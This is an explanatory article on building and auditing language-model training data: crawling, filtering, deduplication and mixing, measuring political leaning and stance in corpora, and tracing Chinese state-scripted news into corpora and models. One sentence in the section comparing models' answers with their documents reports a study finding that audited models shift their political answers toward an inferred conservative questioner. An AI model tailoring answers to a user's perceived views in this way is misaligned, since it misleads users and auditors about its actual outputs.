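# Building Balanced Training Data for Generative AI, and the Limits of Dataset Curation

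## What is training data, and what could "balanced" mean?

Generative models are programs that produce new text or images from statistical patterns in a large collection of examples, called training data. A collection of documents used as training data is a corpus. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, does most of its learning in a first stage called pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Nobody labels the text as true or false, typical or eccentric. The model can learn only from how often things appear in the corpus, so it matters what is common there and what is rare. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), a model tends to do well on text that resembles many examples in its training data and can struggle on other text.

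### From a web page to a trained model

Most of that text comes from the web, very often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. About once a month, Common Crawl copies part of the public web and gives the archives away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of these archives.

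Suppose a regional newspaper posts an opinion column about rent control. The column can enter a corpus only if a crawler, the program that fetches pages, reaches it. Common Crawl prioritizes addresses near the well-linked core of the web. Its crawler also skips pages that a site excludes in its robots.txt file, a short set of instructions for crawlers.

What happens next depends on the developer, and few describe it fully. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text from each page's code and applied mechanical rules: a block list for spam and adult sites, then limits on length, stray symbols and internal repetition. A small classifier identified each document's language, and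 the team kept only those in English. A Spanish translation of the rent-control column would have been removed at this step. Together with some final rules about individual sentences, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

Deduplication, the removal of copies, came next. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left, partly because crawlers repeatedly revisit the same sites. A further pass found near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recent version from each cluster. If forty newspapers had run the column, one copy would probably have survived. Developers deduplicate because repeated text wastes training effort, but doing so also erases evidence of how widely an opinion circulated. After deduplication, 9.7 billion documents remained.

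The team then scored the documents for quality. A quality filter is a rule or small classifier that determines which documents stay in the corpus. Olmo's classifier was trained with plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations among its positive examples, and ordinary web text as negative examples. The team also sorted the documents into 24 topics, including politics, and split each topic into 20 quality tiers.

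In the last step, mixing, developers decide how often each group of documents appears in training. Albalak and colleagues describe the entire process as assigning a whole number to every document. Zero removes the document, one keeps it, and any higher number repeats it. Filtering uses only zero and one, while reweighting, which changes how often documents appear but not their content, can use the full range. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested each one, and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would score best. Within each topic, the team then repeated higher-quality documents more often. In one illustration from the team, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

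The finished mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the starting number. These documents supplied 76% of the mix's tokens, and most of the rest came from academic papers, computer code and mathematical pages. The tests used to choose the mixture covered mathematics, code and question answering, and the chosen mixture favoured pages on science and software. The column's position on rent control played no direct part at any stage, but the procedure does not guarantee that columns on both sides survive at the same rate.

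Other pipelines arrange the steps differently. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai adaptation of the pipeline behind the Allen Institute's Dolma corpus, lists language identification, quality filters, deduplication and content filters, in that order.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but is not yet a dependable assistant. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter round of training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. By the team's own labels, more than half of those tokens were synthetic, meaning that a model generated them. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, then on preference data (records of which of two answers a rater preferred), and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. For the larger Olmo 3 model,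 the stages up to the base model took about 47 days of computing and post-training took about nine. Post-training is shorter but comes last, so an assistant's answer about rent control reflects the example answers and the raters' preferences as well as the corpus.

### Why the raw material is uneven

Curators begin with whatever people have put online, and not everyone is online. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller.

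Far more people read online than write, and the writers can be a much narrower group. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which only 14% of Wikipedia's editors identified as women. Differences in internet access alone cannot explain a figure that low. However, Wikipedia's direct share of a corpus can be small. Together with its sister project Wikibooks, it made up 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix.

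Language models write or revise a growing share of the text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained such text. They used two detection programs and corrected for the errors of each. The figure was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most central ones. This matters for balance because the two least-linked of their six tiers of sites hold about 70% of all pages, and these are where one might hope to find ordinary people's writing.

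Language is the best-documented imbalance. In a July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), English was the main language of 40.6% of pages. Persian, though among the top twenty languages, was the main language of only 0.7%. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compared such figures with the number of speakers. English has about 18% of the world's speakers but 42% of crawled pages. Its share is larger still in the datasets people make from the web, reaching 57% of the volume of text datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish all have much smaller shares of the data than of the world's speakers. In some small languages, a few institutions can supply a sizeable share of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces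 between 5% and 18% of the pages in several of these languages to state media.

Finally, developers can use only what they can obtain. Paywalls and robots.txt files keep some text out of crawls that respect them, and a page that anyone can read may still be under copyright. Existing datasets can also have restrictive licences, which led the Olmo team to rebuild some mathematical datasets from scratch. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that respecting robots.txt barely reduces a model's general knowledge. This finding does not settle whether the sites that opt out differ in outlook from those that stay.

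### Three things called bias

The word "bias" covers at least three different properties of a corpus, and a remedy for one may leave the others as they were.

A corpus can hold too few documents about a group, or too few by its members. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.9 billion documents from two open corpora and used web addresses to link about a quarter of them to a country or territory. It counted 1.33 billion English documents linked to Britain and 546 Chichewa documents linked to Malawi. Yet when the material was grouped into large world regions, every region had at least some text in each of 14 cultural categories. Earlier versions of the analysis had found no text for the entire Caribbean until the team used all of the English data instead of a sample. A group that is rare in a corpus can therefore seem absent in a small sample. The method also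 cannot establish whether a document is by a member of a group, because a web address may connect a page to Malawi but does not identify the author.

A corpus might mention women as often as men and still have skewed associations, such as pairing engineers with "he" and nurses with "she". This skew is in a conditional frequency, such as the share of men among the engineers the corpus mentions. Adding documents about women does not change that share unless some of them mention women who are engineers.

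Balance can also refer to the spread of opinion. A document's leaning is whether it favours the political left, the right or neither, while its stance is whether it supports or opposes a particular policy. Leaning doesn't determine stance, since a columnist on the right may support rent control. A corpus could cover every region well, pair jobs with genders evenly, and still contain three columns against rent control for every one in favour.

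### Four balance targets

To call that ratio unbalanced is to have some other ratio in mind. A balance target is the distribution of groups or views that a curator wants the data to have. For contested political questions there are four main candidates:

- Equal shares: each side of a question receives the same amount of text. With two sides that means half each, and with *k* sides it means 1/*k* each.
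- Public shares: each view receives text in proportion to the number of people in some stated population who hold it.
- Expert shares: each view receives text in proportion to its support among specialists on the question.
- Minimum coverage: every view receives at least a fixed amount of text. Above that floor the proportions are free to vary.

Suppose that 60% of a country's residents and 20% of its economists support rent control, and that a curator has room for 1,000 opinion columns on the subject. Representing both sides equally would require 500 columns in favour, matching public opinion would require 600, and matching economists' opinion would require 200. A minimum of 100 columns per side would allow any of these mixtures.

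Albalak and colleagues distinguish selection methods that match a reference distribution from those meant to preserve coverage of the whole range while cutting redundancy. Equal, public and expert shares all match a distribution and differ only in the reference. Minimum coverage is closer to the second approach. All four leave choices open, such as which public to consult, who counts as an expert, when two opinions are different enough to be separate views, and whether to count documents or tokens. Associations also require a choice of target, because a curator could pair engineers with women half the time or in line with employment statistics. Researchers disagree about which target is right, and whether any of them should be called "neutral".

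### Open and closed corpora

Checking a corpus against a target requires access to its documents, and several groups have made their corpora public. Besides Dolma, widely used examples include The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI; RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute built for its Falcon models; and CulturaX, a multilingual collection organised by language.

Anyone can search an open corpus and count what is in it. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) ran sixteen kinds of analysis on ten corpora and found that about half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates. Over 60% of the documents in The Pile were duplicates too, which is less surprising because its makers had deliberately repeated some sources. Researchers can also change one part of an open corpus, train a new model on the result and compare it with the old model.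 The Olmo team released a sample of roughly 150 billion tokens for people who cannot afford to train on six trillion.

The open corpora are less independent of each other than their number suggests. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, combined several of them and had to discard 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates, mostly because three of the sources derive from Common Crawl. An imbalance in the crawl can therefore reappear in corpora from different teams.

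The leading companies do not publish their training corpora. Elazar and colleagues complained that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Ettinger and colleagues noted that the pretraining data of leading open-weight models also remain secret, even though anyone can download the models' trained parameters. Outsiders can ask such a model about rent control and record how its answers lean, but without the data they cannot easily tell whether a lopsided answer came from the corpus, the example answers or the raters.

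## How is the political leaning of a corpus measured?

Nobody can read the billions of documents in a modern corpus, so any figure for its political leaning is an estimate. Researchers can look up who published the documents, search for keywords, or label a sample. Haider et al. (2026) note that human annotators struggle to cover even thousands of articles, that keyword counts are far cheaper but miss context, and that commercial ratings give each publisher one fixed place on one scale. Recent audits use language models to label documents. This makes it affordable to label hundreds of thousands of them, but errors in the labels carry over into the results.

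### Labelling a random sample

In an audit they revised in 2026, Ceron and co-authors compared the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with the models' answers. Pythia is a research model that EleutherAI trained on The Pile. The team examined RefinedWeb for Falcon 2, and for Olmo 3 it examined the main pretraining corpus (Dolma 3), the smaller corpus used in the next round of training (Dolmino 3), the example answers and the preference data.

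The team drew its documents by reservoir sampling, which takes a fair sample from a stream too long to hold in memory. To sample *k* documents, a program keeps the first *k* in the stream. It then adds each later document, number *i*, with probability *k*/*i*, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. Once added, a document survives each later arrival *j* with probability (*j* − 1)/*j*. Multiplying the probabilities of being added and surviving gives each of the *n* documents in the stream a *k*/*n* chance of ending up in the sample, and the method works even when *n* is not known in advance. Each document counts once regardless of length, so a short forum post counts as much as a book.

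Two open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. A document counted as neutral only if both models labelled it neutral. If only one model labelled it left or right, that label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used, because Gemma had done better on news articles. This rule catches more political text than either model would alone, but it also includes every neutral document that either model wrongly labels as political. If each model wrongly flagged 7% of neutral articles, and never the same ones, the pair would wrongly flag 14%.

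By this measure, about 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents were politically engaged, meaning they leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a ratio of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora and of 6.28 and 4.46 in the two post-training datasets. Equal shares would require a ratio of 1, while matching the public's political leanings would require survey data that the audit does not supply.

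The team grouped up to 3,000 political documents from each side by topic. In Dolma 3, left and right shared 16 of their 20 most common topics, including elections, policing, schools and climate change. The topics common only on the left were LGBTQ rights, gender equality, racism, and energy and housing. Those common only on the right were markets and prices, tax legislation, internet regulation, and Christianity. The top words for the Christianity topic are "god", "jesus", "christ" and "church", none of which names a policy. If the classifier labeled ordinary sermons as right-leaning, it overstated the amount of right-leaning political text.

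The post-training data raise a similar doubt. One frequent topic in the example answers has "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its top words, which seem to come from exchanges where an assistant declines to generalise about a group of people. Such text may well teach a model something political, but it differs from an opinion column, so ratios of 6.28 in one dataset and 2 in another may not describe the same kind of imbalance.

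Most neutral documents have nothing to do with politics. When the team sorted 30,000 of them, the largest clusters held casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A cluster on government and elections held only 658 documents.

### How much can the classifier's mistakes matter?

Sampling error has little effect on these ratios. The classifier labelled 28,456 documents in the Dolma 3 sample as left or right, enough to estimate the left share to within about half a percentage point. The classifier's mistakes could affect the ratios far more.

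Ceron and co-authors tested the classifier on NewsLean, a collection of news articles with known leanings. Its recall, the share of articles of a given leaning that it labelled correctly, was 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. Missing more left-leaning than right-leaning documents would make it understate the left share. If it missed web documents at the same rates and made no other errors, the true left-to-right ratios in the pretraining data would be higher by a factor of 0.75/0.59, or about 1.27, and would range from 2.1 to 3.2.

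But the classifier also gave a leaning to 14% of the neutral news articles, and that error rate cannot hold on the web. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 62,000 neutral documents in the Dolma 3 sample, more than twice the total number it labelled left or right. Even if all 28,456 of its labels were wrong, the error rate on the sample's roughly 440,000 neutral documents would be at most about 6.5%. A lower rate on the web is plausible, since a page of Python code is harder to mistake for partisan writing than a neutral report on Congress. But since this error rate from the news test fails on the web, there is no good reason to trust the others there, including the recall figures that made the left share look understated.

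Small error rates matter because neutral documents are so common. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 web pages, 3,000 lean left, 2,000 lean right and 95,000 are neutral, so the true left-to-right ratio is 1.5. With the recall figures from the news test, a classifier would find 1,770 of the left-leaning pages and 1,500 of the right-leaning ones, for a ratio of 1.18. If it also mislabels 1% of the neutral pages, or 950 of them, as left-leaning, the ratio rises to 1.81. If it labels those 950 pages right-leaning instead, the ratio falls to 0.72, and right-leaning pages appear to outnumber left-leaning ones.

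Classifier error alone could produce the left majority in Dolma 3, but only if the errors were strongly one-sided. At a left-to-right ratio of 1.66, the lowest in any of the pretraining corpora, the sample would contain about 7,000 more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. To produce that surplus, the classifier would have to misread about 7,000 more neutral documents as left-leaning than as right-leaning, or 1.6% of all the neutral documents.

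The direct test is to have people check web documents. The team had two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and record each document's stance on eight policies, then converted these stances into leanings. For example, support for environmental protection counts as left, and support for strict limits on migration counts as right. But the team had picked the 200 documents for their closeness to policy questions, so they include few of the ordinary pages that make up most of a corpus. A low error rate could do the most damage among those ordinary pages.

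The team also measured leaning without the classifier, by counting documents from outlets with a known leaning. In the three datasets examined, 80% to 86% of such documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, these documents made up roughly 1% or less of each sample, and most outlets on the team's list lean left. An earlier version of the audit weighted the outlets to correct for this imbalance, which lowered the left share to between 59% and 65%, a left-to-right ratio between about 1.5 and 1.9. The classifier's count also leans left, with a slightly higher ratio.

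Other work gives reasons for caution about automatic labels. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that existing classifiers tend to recognise an article's source, even when they are trained only to predict its leaning. A general-purpose model that follows instructions may behave differently, but it has also been trained on a lot of text from well-known outlets. Its accuracy on news may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on an anonymous blog. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) compared a language model's labels with human ones and found that the model leaned left overall but right on some topics. A model that leans left may label left-leaning text as neutral, which would fit the low recall for left-leaning articles, and it could make the opposite error on topics where it leans right.

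The audit's history shows that the measured size of a political lean depends heavily on the annotator. The first version used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, to annotate Olmo 2's training data, RefinedWeb and The Pile, and reported ratios from 2.3 to 12. When the team changed the classifier and moved to newer data, the direction of the lean stayed the same but the ratios changed.

### From leaning to stance

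Because leaning does not determine stance, Ceron and co-authors also used language models to judge whether each document supported, opposed or took no position on each of the eight policies. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus's stance score is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

The score is 1 if every document that takes a position is in favour, −1 if every one is against, and 0 if they divide evenly. Three supporters for every opponent give 0.5. The formula leaves out neutral documents, so it is the same for three documents against one as for 3,000 against 1,000. These are the team's counts for RefinedWeb, with the resulting scores for RefinedWeb and The Pile:

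| Policy | Support counts as | In support | Opposed | RefinedWeb score | The Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
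| Law and order | right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

All eight scores fall on the left under the team's coding, but by very different margins. Documents in favour of environmental protection outnumber those against by almost four to one, while opinion on migration is close to even. A curator who wanted equal shares on every question would need to rebalance the documents on the environment far more than those on migration, and could not learn this from the overall left-right ratio.

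The stance labels have errors too. The annotators' agreement on the 200 documents, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 depending on the policy. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that annotators reach, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate that chance would produce. Two people who agree on 85% of documents, when chance would give 71%, score 0.48. Where trained readers disagree that often, a classifier has no firm answer to match. The two language models that the team tested had an average precision (the share of a label's uses that were right) of 0.77 and 0.78. Precision was lowest for law and order, at 0.69 for both. Some of the test figures rest on very few documents, since only eight of the 200 opposed one of the policies.

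Changing the classifier can change these scores substantially. In Olmo 2's pretraining data, the older classifier labelled about eight documents as favouring a larger welfare state for each one against, while the newer classifier labels about three. The older classifier's results leaned slightly against an open foreign policy, but the newer classifier counts 859 documents in favour and 534 against.

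### Do models answer as their documents lean?

The team next asked the models to respond to 239 political statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement, for example, was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, and in twelve prompt formats. Each model answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The team used the same formula as for documents to score agreement and disagreement, then combined the statement scores into one score per policy, giving more weight to statements that a model answered consistently.

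Across the eight policies, the models' scores and their training data's scores had an average correlation of 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant.

This correlation does not show that the documents caused the answers. With only eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the standard 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. A high correlation also does not mean that a model is as moderate or as extreme as its corpus. A model that always agreed with left-wing proposals could correlate strongly with a corpus that favoured them by three to two.

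A harder problem is that the pretraining corpora are nearly interchangeable, as the table above suggests. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's answers would therefore match The Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb, which it learned from. Separating the influence of one corpus from what all English web text has in common would require corpora that differ more.

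Part of the agreement could also come from how the documents were labelled. Language models did the labelling, and they probably learned from much the same web text as the models that answered the questions. The answering models' measured leanings also vary with the format of the question, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that they shift to the right when a conservative Republican seems to be asking. Only experiments that change the data and train models on the result can show whether the data causes the leaning.

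### Searching for particular disputes

A random sample contains few documents about any one question, so researchers can instead search the entire corpus for documents about that question and score those. Elazar and colleagues built a tool for such searches as part of their survey of open corpora. It uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A researcher can then count or retrieve the documents that match a combination of words without reading through the whole corpus each time. Reading through C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl, would mean processing 365 million documents for every search.

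*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used the tool to study 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. The researchers chose these cases because political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each one, which let them compare a corpus with public opinion as well as with a model.

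For each case, the team searched Dolma for words describing the dispute together with the names of the parties. The search terms for a case on execution methods were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". The searches yielded between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated. The team averaged the ratings and converted the result to a probability. To get a comparable figure for the models, it asked each one about each case 30 times and recorded how often its answers supported the court's decision.

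The corpus matched public opinion on some rulings but not others. In the case that banned employers from firing people for being gay, 83% of respondents supported the ruling, and the Dolma documents averaged 4.75 out of 5 in its favour. 79% of respondents also supported the ruling that allowed lethal injection, but the documents averaged 2.25. People who write about execution methods online may well be people who object to them, in which case the corpus reflects the views of those who care enough to write about the issue.

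The answers of two Olmo models correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both correlations are highly significant with 32 cases but well below 0.88, and a correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases. The models' answers had no comparable relation to public opinion, and a test designed for correlations that share a variable confirmed that they were closer to the corpus than to any of the human groups. For Llama 3 70B, the test found no significant difference between its correlation with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed training data (0.53), and its correlation with the views of Democrats (0.48).

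GPT-4o's answers also correlated with Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. As in the audit of eight policies, a model's resemblance to a corpus does not show that the model learned from that particular corpus. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the English-language corpora. Xu and colleagues suspect that its training text in other languages expressed a different mix of views. They also found no link between the Olmo models' answers and the post-training data, but they found documents on only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other.

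The results of this method depend on the keywords. Searching for the names of the parties is precise but favours legal commentary, and it may miss a personal account of an abortion that never mentions a court case. The team also left out documents that were too long for the rating model. When it repeatedly dropped a fifth of the documents for each case, the averages barely changed, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on individual documents. This test can't show what different keywords would have found, because all the smaller sets came from the same search. The model's ratings were reasonable. Their rank correlation with a research assistant's ratings was 0.68 on 60 documents, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators on the first 20.

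*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) searched C4, the corpus Google used for its T5 model, for documents on 15 contested topics. A language model judged the documents from the viewpoints of several invented personas, so that no single outlook would decide the labels. The study corrected for the number of tests because, with 15 topics and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false finding more than half the time if the topics were independent. An ordinary test that detects no difference between left and right may simply have too little data, so the study also used equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that a topic is balanced by checking whether the difference falls within a margin set beforehand.

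The study found that C4 leans strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but is fairly balanced on economic topics. The result on social issues matches the audit by Ceron and co-authors, but the economic result fits less well. Their audit found almost three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour in RefinedWeb, which also comes from Common Crawl. The two studies used different corpora, definitions and annotators, any of which could explain the difference. For now, the evidence that English web text leans left is much stronger on social questions than on economic ones.

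### What a single axis in English leaves out

A left-right scale gives each document one position, even if its author holds views from both sides. A libertarian may want open borders and low taxes, and a populist may want closed borders and generous pensions. A corpus written half by such libertarians and half by such populists could score as balanced without including any writing by conventional conservatives or social democrats. Writers on both the left and the right also differ in how much they trust established institutions.

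Even assigning policies to the left or right requires judgement. Ceron and co-authors code support for a restrictive financial policy as right-wing. In the first version of their paper, they pointed out that such a policy can belong to either side, because the left may want to reduce a deficit by raising taxes.

The scale also transfers poorly to other countries' politics. Indian party politics is one of the most common topics among both the left- and right-leaning documents in The Pile, with Narendra Modi and his party, the BJP, among the top words. To label those documents, the classifier had to place Indian disputes on a scale that the team had checked against news outlets popular in the United States. The European statements caused a similar problem. Those on foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, whereas the pretraining documents that the team read on the subject were about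 the Middle East, Ukraine and American trade. A corpus and a model can therefore receive scores on the same policy area while addressing different questions.

Results in one language may not hold in another. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared models' positions on American and Chinese issues and found that the language of the prompt had the largest effect on Chinese issues, especially sovereignty and human rights. A model's country of origin mattered more on American governance and foreign policy. Researchers cannot use an audit of English documents to predict what a model will write about Taiwan in Chinese. A left-right label would also fail to identify government-scripted news, which may praise a leader without taking a left or right position. Researchers look for such text by matching documents against known state media.

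## How does state-controlled media enter training data?

Governments can shape what people publish and so skew a corpus before anyone curates it. China is the best-documented case. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese government text from newspapers into an open corpus and then looked for its effects in commercial models. They study state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for distribution. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they oppose.

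The team had two collections of such news. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

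### Government scripts in an open corpus

In the first of six studies, the team searched for this text in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents and derives from Common Crawl. It broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the counts. If sequence *i* occurs *a*ᵢ times in one document and *b*ᵢ times in another, their cosine similarity is

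Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The result is 0 when the documents share no sequence and 1 when they have the same sequences in the same proportions. For two documents of equal length in which no sequence repeats, it is the fraction of sequences they share. The team counted a pair as a match at 0.2 or above, or about one sequence in five. Stock phrases can overlap by chance, so two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%. Both figures rose at higher scores.

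Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was about 3% to 24% for documents that named political leaders or institutions, depending on the name, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. A good deal of what a model learns from this corpus about the party's Central Committee therefore comes from the party itself.

Waight and colleagues put the 3.1 million documents at about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison somewhat overstates the state's relative share, because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages at Wikipedia's own address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the government's, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes state-coordinated media about 12 times as common. This is the fairer figure, since the Wikipedia and state media collections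 were of similar size. However, the 1.64% is too low as a measure of all state text, because the two state media collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes. Articles from Xinhua, the main state news agency, and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news matched CulturaX at even higher rates.

### Why a list of blocked sites would miss most of it

Dropping known government and news sites from the crawl would remove only 12% of the matched documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a party committee's news portal and the central government's website, but also a site for reading novels and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machinery maker. Together, the ten supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches.

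Such a list would also remove many documents that don't match state-coordinated media. By the team's figures, of every 10,000 Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 164 match state-coordinated media and about 764 come from the listed sites, but only about 20 do both. Blocking the sites would therefore remove 764 documents to catch 20 of the 164. The true trade-off may be better, because some of the other 744 would be state-run news outside the two collections and the team's list probably misses some government and news sites, but it would have to be far better for the list to be an effective filter.

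The matches are scattered because few are reprints. Most share only some passages with a scripted article, often on a page that combines several unrelated items. Some sites are required to carry the government's scripts, and crawlers copy them from there. Waight and colleagues think it is more common for officials, companies and ordinary users to repeat the state's standard phrases without being ordered to. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but deduplication offers little protection because two pages that contain the same official paragraph in different surroundings are not near-copies.

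Matching by text, as the researchers did, works better than matching by address. But using it as a filter would require a collection of scripts for every government of concern, and few such collections exist. The filter would also remove pages that quote an official statement to criticise it. Political subjects would lose the largest share of documents, up to a quarter.

### Have commercial models seen it?

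OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in the second study the team tested what the companies' models had memorised. Models can reproduce only a small share of their training data (earlier researchers estimated about 1% for GPT-J, an open model), and they are more likely to memorise text that is repeated. The team therefore looked for phrases that were common in state-coordinated media and distinctive of it. It used lasso regression, which keeps only the most predictive of many candidates, to choose 1,000 such phrases of twenty words each and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages.

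Each model was given the first ten words of a phrase and asked to continue it. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one. By this measure, five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rates fell by about half.

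The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary phrases, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. To check whether the models completed slogans only because each slogan had one possible ending, the team counted the endings that each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, many of which were boilerplate, such as notices that reprinting an article does not imply endorsement.

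A model can memorise a slogan without training on whole articles, since slogans also circulate on their own. For a tougher test, the team took three sentences at random from each of 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced the second half of 37 different passages. Some are formulaic, such as condolence messages to foreign presidents, but the endings contain details of particular events. The test shows that some scripted news reached these models, but it cannot show how much.

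### Adding state media to a model

In the third study, the researchers changed the training data and measured the result, which the audits in the previous section did not do. Training a large model from scratch several times would have cost too much, so they continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese and probably almost no state-coordinated media.

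They trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the team had matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The second set, the unscripted articles, is the important control. If scripted news shifted the answers only because it is Chinese political news, the unscripted articles should shift them just as much. The match was imperfect because the topics were as broad as "local politics", so two paired articles could cover different events.

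The team saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. It then gave every saved version, and the original model, the same short post-training on about 6,700 mostly English examples so that they could answer questions. The team asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added documents made no difference, each saved version's answers would be chosen about half the time.

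After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copy gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. The original model said that China is an autocracy when asked. After 64,000 examples of scripted news, the copy denied this and called China a socialist democracy. The copy trained on unscripted news also denied it but described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called China autocratic.

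All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government on average, the scripted news most of all. The gap between scripted and unscripted news suggests that the government's wording has an effect in addition to that of the subject matter. Ordinary web pages also moved the model in the government's favour, even though the team had removed every page whose similarity to any state-coordinated document exceeded 0.1, half the threshold for a match. A developer who adds Chinese text only to improve a model's Chinese may therefore shift its politics too, even after filtering out the pages that match known scripts.

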